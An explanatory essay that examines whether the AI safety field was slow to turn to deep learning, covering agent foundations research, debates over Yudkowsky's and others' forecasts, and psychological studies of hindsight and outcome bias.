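# Hindsight bias in judging how fast the AI safety field should have turned to deep learning

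## What the safety field was working on when deep learning arrived

Deep learning builds AI systems by training many-layered neural networks on data rather than writing their behaviour by hand, and it underlies today's most capable AI. The safety field consists of the researchers and funders who, from the 2000s on, worked to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. It was small when deep learning had its first large success in 2012, and most of its research then had little to do with neural networks. Critics have since argued that the field turned to deep learning too slowly. Defenders answer that nobody in the early 2010s could know how far the method would lead. Anyone who judges between them today knows the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

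### Neural networks before 2012

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative value with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network with many layers is called deep. In a network that sorts photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel and the last layer gives a score for each label, such as "cat" or "lorry".

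Training sets the network's weights, which start out random, so its first answers are useless. For each example, the computer measures the error, works out how a slight increase in each weight would change it, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that reduces it. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small step size. After millions of corrections, the network labels photographs well, including ones outside its training data. No programmer has written a rule for recognising a cat. Whatever rule the network follows is spread across its weights, and even its makers have trouble interpreting it.

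Researchers had this recipe by the 1980s, but most preferred other methods in the 1990s and 2000s. Networks with many layers were hard to train because the correction signal tended to fade as it passed back through the layers. Labelled data was scarce and computers were slow. Other methods, such as support vector machines, often did as well or better on the tests of the time and were easier to analyse mathematically.

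Researchers were also wary of grand claims about AI in general. According to a report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), over-promising had brought on several "AI winters". Before deep learning took off, many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over that role.

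### The safety field in 2012

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, one of two institutes at the centre of the safety field. The other was the Singularity Institute in California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher with no formal education after high school, founded in 2000 and which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines able to improve themselves do so repeatedly and far surpass human intelligence. For years the institute put much of its effort into finding an audience, through an annual conference and Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Its technical programme was young. In March 2012 it had more peer-reviewed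 publications due that year than it had produced in the previous eleven years.

Headcounts for the period are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field had about 50 full-time technical staff in 2015. A reader who was there at the time remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high, because the model used each organisation's current staff count for every year since its founding. The 2012 figure was presumably lower still. If the field had 20 people, one person changing subject would have shifted 5% of it.

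### An agent that must trust its successor

MIRI's main line of research, later called agent foundations, was mathematical work on how an ideal reasoning agent should make decisions, reason about itself and modify itself, whatever AI method its builders use. One of its central problems is how an AI can trust another AI that it builds.

Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because a cleverer successor will think of actions the AI cannot foresee. It needs a general argument that the successor will do only what T proves safe, and that whatever T proves safe really is safe. The second half of that argument fails. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from the 1950s, if T proves "if T proves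 S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T also proves S. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent T therefore cannot establish its own reliability in the way the argument requires. The AI can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but then each generation is weaker than its parent, when self-improvement should make it stronger.

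The *Tiling Agents* entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the field's discussion took place, calls the inability to form this trust the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" when it can create similar or better versions of itself in a repeating pattern. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason by strict logic, but left open the case of agents that reason with probabilities, as any real-world agent must.

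They wanted proof, where an engineer would normally test, because small risks add up. If each self-modification carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive a thousand modifications is about 37 percent (0.999^1000). A mathematical proof adds no new risk at each step, provided its axioms are true. Yudkowsky conceded that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The defence was that someone who cannot say how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power does not understand the game well enough to program a real chess computer, and the same might hold for stable self-modification.

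The analogy explains why the work was appealing better than it shows that the work was useful, and Yudkowsky admitted he was unsure it carried over. Progress was also slow. Twelve years later, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) was still sketching basic results for agents that weigh probabilities.

The research rested on a particular picture of AI. At a strategy meeting that MIRI held in October 2013, Yudkowsky maintained that safe AI would need lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent utility function, meaning an explicit rule for scoring outcomes that people could inspect. He did not think it would be enough to watch a system behave well and draw statistical conclusions from that. The outlook extended beyond MIRI. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a later and much broader agenda that drew partly on MIRI's, included the goal of verifying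 AI systems built from separate modules, with the predictive model in one and the utility function in another. A trained neural network does not necessarily divide into such modules.

### The accusation, the reply and three questions

Critics say the safety field kept studying idealised reasoners while deep learning was visibly advancing, and so had too few people who understood neural networks when it needed them. Jacob Steinhardt, then a computer science graduate student at Stanford, made an early form of this criticism at the same 2013 meeting, when he said that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. But he was defending statistical methods in general, and deep learning was only one of them.

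The standard reply is that deep learning was one of many candidate methods in the early 2010s, and that it became clear only in retrospect that it would succeed. People who did not know which method would succeed could reasonably choose research that did not depend on any one of them.

The two sides often answer different questions, because the dispute combines three. The first is whether deep learning would lead to general AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The second is how much of the field's effort should have moved to deep learning by a given date. The third is whether safety work on the networks of that date would have helped with later systems.

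Whether a researcher should have moved from agent foundations to deep learning safety depended on how much good the work would do in each field, as well as on how likely deep learning was to produce general AI. Let *p* be the probability that general AI will come from deep learning, *b* the good that a year of one person's work on deep learning safety does if it comes that way, and *a* the good that the same year would do, on average, in agent foundations. Moving the person makes sense when *p* × *b* is greater than *a*. If *p* is only 10 percent, the move is still right when *b* is twenty times *a*, but if *p* is 90 percent, it is wrong when *b* equals *a*. Neither a critic who shows that the forecast should have been higher nor a defender who shows that it was uncertain has therefore settled whether anyone should have changed jobs.

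Some people at the time worried that early safety work of any kind might not be tractable. In a 2011 exchange, Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed how hard it was to value safety tools made long before anyone needed them (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). In a critique of the institute in May 2012, Karnofsky repeated a comparison from that exchange, that some of its work seemed like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. In 2013, a commenter on the tiling paper wrote that there were so many possible designs for general AI that work on any single one would probably prove irrelevant, and that it might be better to wait until the real design became clearer. Neither Karnofsky nor the commenter was asking for a move to neural networks, and the commenter preferred to spend the money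 on training people to reason well and on getting good people into positions of influence.

### Grades of response

"Turning to deep learning" can mean anything from reading the papers to working on nothing else, so the useful measure is the response share, the fraction of the field's effort that goes to problems specific to deep learning. The boundaries below are rough.

| Grade | Response share | In a field of 20 people |
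|---|---|---|
| Watching | Close to zero | Someone follows the results and decides in advance which ones would change the plan |
| Small team | Up to about a tenth | One or two people work on neural networks full time |
| Large share | A quarter to a half | Five to ten people do, and new recruits need the skills |
| Full turn | Most of the field | Agent foundations becomes a sideline |

The lower grades take little effort, so weak evidence is enough to justify them. Watching, for example, takes a few hours a week. A full turn in 2012 would have meant giving up nearly all other technical safety research in the world, and justifying it would have required both a confident forecast and a good case that the work was tractable. The first person to move also tends to do more good than the fifteenth, because the first can pick the most promising problem. A middling forecast therefore usually supports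 one of the intermediate grades.

The field did eventually turn to deep learning, though the timing is still disputed. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts roughly 600 technical staff in 2025, of whom only eight work at active groups listed under agent foundations. Most of the others study language models, the inner workings of neural networks or related empirical problems.

### Deep learning in December 2026

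Neural networks have now proved major open conjectures in mathematics and carry out software tasks that take skilled people hours, which almost nobody expected in 2012.

The length of software tasks that AI models can complete has grown quickly. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, rates models by the longest tasks they can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled human would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest tasks that any model could complete with 80 percent reliability on 20 April 2026 were an hour and a half long. That length doubled within three weeks.

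The forecast is still not completely settled, and many researchers have doubted that present methods will reach general AI. More than three quarters of respondents to a survey of the AAAI community, included in AAAI's March 2025 report, thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce general AI, according to Fortune (2025). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had said much the same about language models a month earlier. Of those who answered the AAAI survey's questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

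Those answers are now old for this field, and they came mostly from outside the companies that train the largest models. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent listed academia as their main affiliation, 19 percent listed corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer, so the figure on general AI may come from fewer than 475 people. The wording also matters, because someone who thinks that larger versions of today's systems will fall short may still expect general AI to come from neural networks with some new idea added. LeCun's remark was about language models and leaves that possibility open.

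More recently, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about general AI. It counted only a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. An expert who held all these median views would therefore give general AI about a 40 percent chance by 2050. Under the same assumption, the median year for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, was 2047.

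Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts were already coming true before the survey closed. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage software tasks of three to four hours with 80 percent reliability, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when general AI would arrive, but not which method would produce it. An expert who gives an 80 percent chance to general AI by any method can give at most 80 percent to its arrival through deep learning, and may give much less.

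## The case that the field was slow, and the answers to it

The best-known accusations of slowness date from 2021 or later, after language models had shown how much large networks could do. Some critics say that Yudkowsky was a poor forecaster, or that MIRI staked its work on neural networks failing. Others grant that the field eventually turned to machine learning, but object to the area of it that the field chose to work on, or to the consequences of the turn.

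### Yudkowsky as a forecaster

By 2022 Yudkowsky was telling the public that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought newcomers were giving that estimate too much weight. His *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) is not about the field's speed, but it lists earlier predictions by Yudkowsky that Garfinkel considered dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. Two years later he apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass human intelligence, probably around 2008 or 2010.

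The item on the list that bears on deep learning comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement with a few deep insights and little computing power. Their program would rewrite its own code and soon surpass everyone else. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating the importance of computing power and accumulated content, roughly what people now call data. Deep learning has since used enormous amounts of both. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's picture reflected the AI of the time, which was closer to ordinary programming than to training.

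One of Yudkowsky's arguments in that debate was that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the recipe for a brain cannot be very long, and a fairly short program might be enough for intelligence. Garfinkel finds that plausible, but a short program may still need a vast amount of computation, as deep learning does. The code that defines and trains a network can be short, but training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used 10,000 processors. Yudkowsky's admirers cite the short code as evidence that he won the debate, while his critics cite the computation. Hanson did not foresee neural networks either. He praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

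Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that reading old papers and mailing lists had left him with an impression of repeated overconfidence, and that he had written down the cases that came to mind before realising he could not show they were typical. A list of failures is not enough to work out Yudkowsky's success rate. But the 2008 debate does show that Yudkowsky expected computing power to matter little, and a person who expects that has less reason to watch a method that improves with computing power. Hanson disputed the point at the time, so this criticism does not depend on knowing the outcome.

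Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2021, objected in the discussion under Garfinkel's post. He argued that people who break new ground always have mixed records, and that most people without visible failures have never made a large claim. He also said that hindsight bias makes it hard for readers, who now find the arguments for AI risk familiar, to see how much worse they would have done at inventing them. Ngo wanted people to discount Yudkowsky's confidence but still take his ideas seriously. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities. Garfinkel's position is stronger on the question of speed, because someone can be good at noticing a danger without knowing which technology will cause it.

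Ngo and another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, then argued about whether such probabilities affect decisions. Ngo thought that an estimate twice as high as it should be would rarely change a decision about a grant, since other uncertainties are larger. Shah replied that estimates often differ by much more than that. If AI is 99.99 percent likely to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000, but if the figure is 50 percent, it matters in one case in two. In the same way, raising the chance that deep learning leads to general AI from 20 to 40 percent may not change anyone's decisions, but raising it from 1 to 40 percent multiplies the expected value of work on its safety by forty. A critic therefore needs to know roughly how low the field's estimate was, and Yudkowsky seems never to have published a number.

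### A lost bet against neural networks

One forum critic, who had long favoured neural networks, wrote that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost just as heavily. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that this was true in two ways. First, before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky had not predicted that neural networks would be a big deal. He had expected some other approach, neither neural nor symbolic (rule-based), to reach milestones such as mastering the board game Go. Second, MIRI considered deep learning too hard to align with its makers' intended aims, so it looked for kinds of AI that would be easier to align. It thought the search would probably fail, but that success would be valuable enough to make it worth trying.

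The forecast was wrong. The search was a deliberate long shot, so its failure is poor evidence that it was a bad idea. Bensinger added that the loss most relevant to MIRI's strategy would have been finding that deep networks were easy to align, and he was as pessimistic as ever about aligning them.

The critic replied that a preference for safer methods is worth little if those methods never had a chance. That is much easier to say now, but the objection doesn't depend on hindsight. In 2012, a handful of people designing AI from scratch for safety had only a small chance of reaching general AI before an entire industry using whatever worked best. The criticism would therefore stand even if neural networks had failed and another method had won.

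Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who followed deep learning closely, defended Yudkowsky in 2023. According to Branwen, Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. He mainly objected that nobody could see how they reached their decisions, which would make them extremely hard to trust with great power. Branwen thought this was still true, and quoted a leading interpretability researcher who admitted that researchers in that area do not know how the networks do what they do. Yudkowsky's mistake was about timing, and Branwen had made it too, along with nearly everyone on LessWrong who had looked into the subject. In 2008 powerful neural networks seemed a very long way off, and the best-known achievements of existing ones were things like winning contests in reading handwritten digits.

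Good written evidence supports what Branwen says about safety. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky called neural networks opaque and said that nobody could easily make them otherwise. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which the world has a stock of mature, powerful AI techniques but cannot build a safe AI from any of them without redoing decades of work. Much of the safety field worries about something very similar today. But critics can also cite the passage. The possibility that opaque methods might mature first was a reason to look for transparent alternatives, which is where MIRI put its effort, but it was also a reason for somebody to study how to make the opaque ones safer.

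The part about timing is less well supported. A reader answered Branwen with a talk that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave at Google in 2007. Hinton had trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a layer of a few dozen units and then reconstruct them. The training needed no labels, so it could use a lot of data, and a small second network could then learn to identify the digits from the compressed versions. The reader thought this was the first real leap in decades, but Branwen had considered similar results a toy. Success on digits doesn't show which of them was right, because other methods of the time could also read digits well.

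Yudkowsky's later remarks suggest that he was wrong about how far models like GPT could go without new ideas, and not only about dates. In a published conversation with Ngo in 2021, he said that the evidence so far did not convince him that a vastly enlarged GPT would perform like a human. On a podcast in 2023, he said that GPT-4 had gone past the point where he had expected this approach to stop, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong. A researcher who doubts that a method can go far without new ideas has less reason to prepare for it at any date.

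### The wrong part of machine learning

In a series of posts in 2022, the machine learning researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside criticised how the safety field had divided its effort. Until recently, they wrote, it had spent a very large fraction of its resources on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. That left few people for the rest of deep learning. (Reinforcement learning often uses deep networks too, but researchers commonly kept the term "deep learning" for networks trained on existing data such as text and images.)

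The field had followed a fashion for reinforcement learning. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program trained partly by this method, beat one of the world's best Go players, and many people came to think that such agents would lead to general AI. Labelling data by hand was expensive, while an agent could practise in a cheap simulation. OpenAI worked almost entirely on reinforcement learning at first. But by 2022, models trained on ordinary text had achieved far more than these agents.

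Hendrycks and Woodside expected new methods to overtake reinforcement learning and perhaps make the safety research done on it obsolete. Since then, AI companies have made reinforcement learning a standard stage in training language models, first with human ratings as the reward and later with tasks whose answers a computer can check. Experience with reinforcement learning that looked misspent in 2022 therefore looks more useful in 2026, and someone who judged the field's choice in both years could have reached different verdicts.

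They also objected to treating AI as a branch of mathematics. In the 1980s, they noted, many very able people approached computer vision through geometry and optimisation. That work did not solve the problem, and in the 2010s neural networks, with large collections of images and fast computers, got much further. They wrote that researchers cannot choose which approach will work. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to build capable AI from theorems, but a weaker argument against agent foundations, because high scores on image tests do not show what makes a reasoner trustworthy.

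Hendrycks and Woodside also gave the field's defenders one of their better arguments. They found it very hard to imagine that anyone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could have developed a technique that was still useful in 2022. In their view, hardly anything in computer vision from before 2012 still had much influence, and language methods from before BERT, a network Google released in 2018, were almost entirely irrelevant. If so, a safety method invented for language software in 2014 would probably have been obsolete five years later. Defenders can reasonably conclude that much early technical work on neural networks would have had no lasting use.

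The two authors also concluded that people, datasets and research habits outlast techniques. If more researchers had taken up safety in 2009, many more professors would have been working on it in 2022, and they could have trained students. Starting early in this way requires very little foresight. A doctoral student who learned machine learning broadly in 2012 could have changed methods along with everybody else, so the field could have recruited such students without knowing which method would win.

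### The complaint that the turn itself went wrong

In August 2026 Ngo made almost the opposite criticism in *What just happened?*, a history of how safety researchers helped to speed up AI. Much of it concerns prosaic alignment, which is research on making AI safe that assumes general AI will come from roughly today's methods. Paul Christiano, who had earlier written papers on agent foundations, made the main public case for this research. Ngo thinks Christiano's forecast has been vindicated, since AI has come much closer to general AI without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence. But he does not think Christiano found a defensible research strategy to go with the forecast.

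As Ngo reconstructs it, Christiano was arguing with two groups. One held that nobody could do useful safety work before knowing more about what powerful AI would look like, which gave people a reason to build it and find out. The other held that neural networks were probably impossible to align, and Ngo understands that MIRI used this view to justify trying to build a different kind of AI itself. Christiano wanted to avoid both conclusions by working on the safety of networks as they were. Ngo argues that Christiano wrongly treated the effort to understand intelligence as useful only to people who meant to build AI from scratch, when a theory of agents might also help to align a network that somebody else built.

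Ngo also blames Christiano for joining OpenAI, where colleagues pursued the same projects for quite different reasons, and for not criticising the company in public. The safety team there worked on training with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger trained without the feedback. Several researchers who cared about alignment then worked on WebGPT, a model that looked things up online, hoping this would make models more honest. Much of WebGPT's code went into ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

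Christiano has answered that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo finds this hard to believe, given the comparison between the two models. The comparison does show that feedback made the answers better. It doesn't show how many people would have used a somewhat worse chatbot, and neither Christiano nor Ngo can run that experiment. Commenters raised the same difficulty about an earlier instalment of Ngo's history. One suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than safety, so any group that drew attention to general AI would have sped it up. Ngo says he is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. He objects that the community said it would advance safety faster than capabilities, did the reverse, and failed to call out the people responsible.

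If he is even partly right, critics who say the field should have turned sooner need to revise their argument, because it assumes that a year of work on deep learning safety did some good. Where such work mostly made AI more capable, its value *b* may have been close to zero or even negative, and an earlier turn would have produced more of it. In that case, a higher probability for deep learning would not have been a reason to move. MIRI's theorems may have achieved little, but they also did little to speed up AI, and Ngo has credited MIRI with a plan that at least failed gracefully.

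John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a related complaint in a postmortem of the field at the end of 2024. He compared most of its researchers to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. He argued that experiments on existing models grow in number because they produce results to show funders and employers, whether or not they address the hard problems, while people who try the hard problems tend to get stuck and drift away. Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people with more technical depth, such as physicists have some years after a doctorate. His complaint is difficult to test because researchers disagree about which problems are the hard ones.

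A mathematician whose research MIRI had supported agreed with much of the postmortem but criticised MIRI for neglecting existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, and for having a "not invented here" attitude. This seems one of the fairer criticisms of the early field. Learning theory is the mathematics of how any system can generalise from data, so MIRI could have taken it up in 2012 without believing in neural networks, and would have been better prepared for them when they came.

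### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2008

People arguing about MIRI's bet keep returning to "Logical or Connectionist AI?", an essay Yudkowsky published on 17 November 2008. Connectionism is an older name for work with neural networks. People outside the field often asked him which of the two kinds of AI he built, and the essay explains why he disliked the question.

Yudkowsky wrote that enthusiasts had marketed neural networks as a rebellion against logic. They argued that because logical AI had failed for decades, the answer must be its opposite. He called this a fallacy, because knowing that ten thousand designs have failed does not help anyone identify which untried design will succeed. He saw neural networks and logic as techniques with different uses. Many designs belonged to neither camp, such as Bayesian networks, which calculate with probabilities. He also admired a robot that had learned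 to run in about a minute using about twenty artificial neurons, but he stressed that its builders understood every neuron.

He believed symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer "the size of the moon". He wrote that neural networks had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, but that this fact by itself did not justify any particular conclusion. In the comments he added, "I'm no fan of neurons".

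Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, later put these lines beside others from the same period, including Yudkowsky's remark that artificial networks resemble brains about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. Turner asked how likely someone who expected neural networks to succeed would be to write such things, compared with someone who did not. If, for illustration, one in ten believers and one in two doubters would have written this way, a reader who started at even odds should now put the odds at five to one that Yudkowsky was a doubter.

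Turner's opponent in the exchange thought Yudkowsky had been making fun of bad reasoning. The networks that excited people in 2007 were not the ones that later succeeded, which took much more work on designs and hardware. The opponent added that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about a method he found promising but dangerous. Turner replied that someone with that worry would do better not to mention neural networks at all, whereas Yudkowsky had repeatedly disparaged them in public. The opponent eventually granted that the remarks count against Yudkowsky's sense of what would work, though not necessarily his sense of what could be made safe.

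At least one reading of the essay predates the quarrel. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* reposted it on LessWrong that October with a two-sentence summary from the site's wiki. According to the summary, people portray logical and connectionist AI as two great opposing sides, when they are only two designs out of many. Its writer had no reason to defend Yudkowsky against the charge of having missed language models, and found no forecast worth recording. A summary this short cannot prove that readers overlooked the scorn, but it does suggest that they took away the point about the false choice.

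On the best reading of the text, Turner is right about Yudkowsky's attitude, but his opponent is right about the argument. Yudkowsky gave no probability and did not predict that neural networks would fail. He plainly expected little from them, though, and a reader who trusted him would have seen no reason to study them.

The essay supports Branwen's account less than one might expect, because it raises no safety objection. Yudkowsky even suggested that a neural network was easier to analyse than a logic program, since the network does its work on the chip, whereas the symbols in a logic program get their meaning from the person who types them in. The evidence for Branwen's account is in the book chapter of the same year, where Yudkowsky called neural networks opaque. The two statements are compatible, because someone can inspect every number in a network without learning what the numbers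 mean.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's weight corrections, seemed almost absurdly obvious in retrospect. Had he not known the history, he would have guessed that researchers took between five minutes and three days to get there from the first simple networks. By his count, it took them seventeen years. He concluded that theory takes a long time and that safety research should therefore start early. The same hindsight may mislead anyone who now finds the promise of neural networks obvious.

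### A conversation that changed in the retelling

In 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum made a more damaging claim, that Yudkowsky had still favoured symbolic AI in about 2015 or 2016 and had later switched to deep learning without explaining why. Deep networks had been succeeding for several years by then, so this would have been a much worse misjudgement than anything in the 2008 essay. Another user quoted the line about the computer the size of the moon and said the claim looked made up. The writer insisted that Yudkowsky had said it in a Facebook group.

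An earlier, different version of the story appears in a question posted on LessWrong in 2023, very probably by the same person. The questioner recalled reading a Facebook discussion, sometime between 2014 and 2017, in which Yudkowsky said that deep learning was not "the royal road" to general AI. The questioner thought that Yudkowsky had also leaned towards symbolic AI, but remembered this less clearly. In the later comments, the person described talking to Yudkowsky directly on Facebook, dated the conversation to 2015 or 2016 in one place and about 2017 in another, and stated Yudkowsky's preference for symbolic AI as fact. One comment described the memory as vivid.

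The writer then looked up the old Facebook comments, and on 18 January 2026 added a correction to several posts, saying that they had "misremembered some important details" of exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger between about 2016 and 2018. They asked readers to treat the earlier account as unreliable and crossed out the claim in two places.

The correction leaves the story about symbolic AI without support, and both Bensinger's account and the 2008 essay contradict that story. Yudkowsky may still have doubted deep learning in 2016, which would fit what Bensinger has said and what Yudkowsky himself said in 2021 and 2023. The detail that the writer had once been least sure of had become the main accusation, and the later versions were so confident that nobody could have known this from reading them. The writer deserves credit for checking, which few people in these arguments have done.

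Memories on the other side are no more reliable. Experiments have found that people who learn how something turned out tend to misremember what they used to think about it. Branwen's 2023 description of how distant neural networks had felt in 2008 relied on a fifteen-year-old memory, though it is more credible than most such recollections because it included Branwen's own mistake. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in the field's debates, said in the discussion of Ngo's history that MIRI was still planning in 2016 to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Asked for a source, he cited a plan from about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and something a former MIRI researcher had told him some time after 2016. He may well be right, but this is weak evidence of what MIRI intended in 2016.

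While writing his history, Ngo was similarly surprised when he went back to an old post by Adam Shimi and found that he had strongly downvoted it at the time. The post was one of the few early discussions of the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies. Ngo thinks he had been afraid of alienating OpenAI.

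## How knowing the outcome distorts judgements of past decisions

Ngo could check his memory because the site had kept a record of his vote. Most people who now judge the safety field have no record of what they would have said about neural networks in 2012. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving two groups the same evidence and telling only one group how things turned out. They have also found a related distortion called outcome bias, which makes a decision look better or worse depending on its result, even to people who know the exact odds the decision maker faced.

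### The same evidence with and without an ending

Fischhoff began this research with *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about. One account described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. One group of students read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All the students then gave a probability for each outcome.

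| Outcome | Average estimate from students who read no ending | Average estimate from students told this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students rated each of the four endings as more likely when they believed it had happened, even though three were false because the British won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons across four events, and the reported outcome was rated more likely in all of them. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds of the reported outcome roughly doubled. If hindsight affected judgements of deep learning to the same degree, a person who would have given it a 20 percent chance in 2012 would now think the evidence of the time supported about 33 percent.

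The ending also changed which facts seemed important to students, who rated the relevance of each sentence on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Hinton's 2007 talk on neural networks may have gained importance in a similar way. It is easy to recognise as a signal now, but much harder to say how it would look if another method had won.

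A war that happened once has no correct probability, so the gap between the groups does not by itself prove that anyone was wrong. Fischhoff's other two experiments had a firmer standard. He asked 80 students who knew an ending to answer as they would have without it, and they still put the reported outcome 9.2 points above the estimates of students who had not known. Another 94 students had to guess how students elsewhere had answered, and those who knew an ending overshot by 8.7 points. Judging what MIRI's staff ought to have seen in 2012 is much the same task.

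Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. When the same people later tried to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had happened, and lower ones to the rest.

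Hindsight bias arises partly because people make sense of an outcome by fitting it into a story. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) report that the bias is stronger when the story is better. Deep learning has a very good story, in which larger networks, more data and faster computers produced steadily better results. People who know it easily forget how many other stories seemed plausible before the outcome was known.

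Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. Psychologists usually report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers within a group). The replication tracker FORRT lists three attempts under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found a *d* of 0.60, a fairly large effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. The third attempt also failed, but it is probably an earlier version of Seda's study, since both concern depressive symptoms and report their results in almost the same words. Chen's team also repeated a 1977 experiment on how people react to scientific results and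 found a *d* of 0.40 among 608 people, according to FORRT's entry on the original, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The bias therefore seems to be real, but it may not be equally strong everywhere.

### Rating a decision when the odds are known

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to 20 students, told them the probabilities, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 had stopped work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions an average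 of 0.70 higher when the outcome was good.

When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should matter, seven said it was irrelevant to the quality of a decision and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

A later experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, so the outcome was no evidence of the decision maker's skill. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his choice to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have won him nothing, but only 9.3 if it would have won him the $300. Critics of the safety field's work on agent foundations are in a similar position, because they know how well deep learning, the method it passed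 over, has done.

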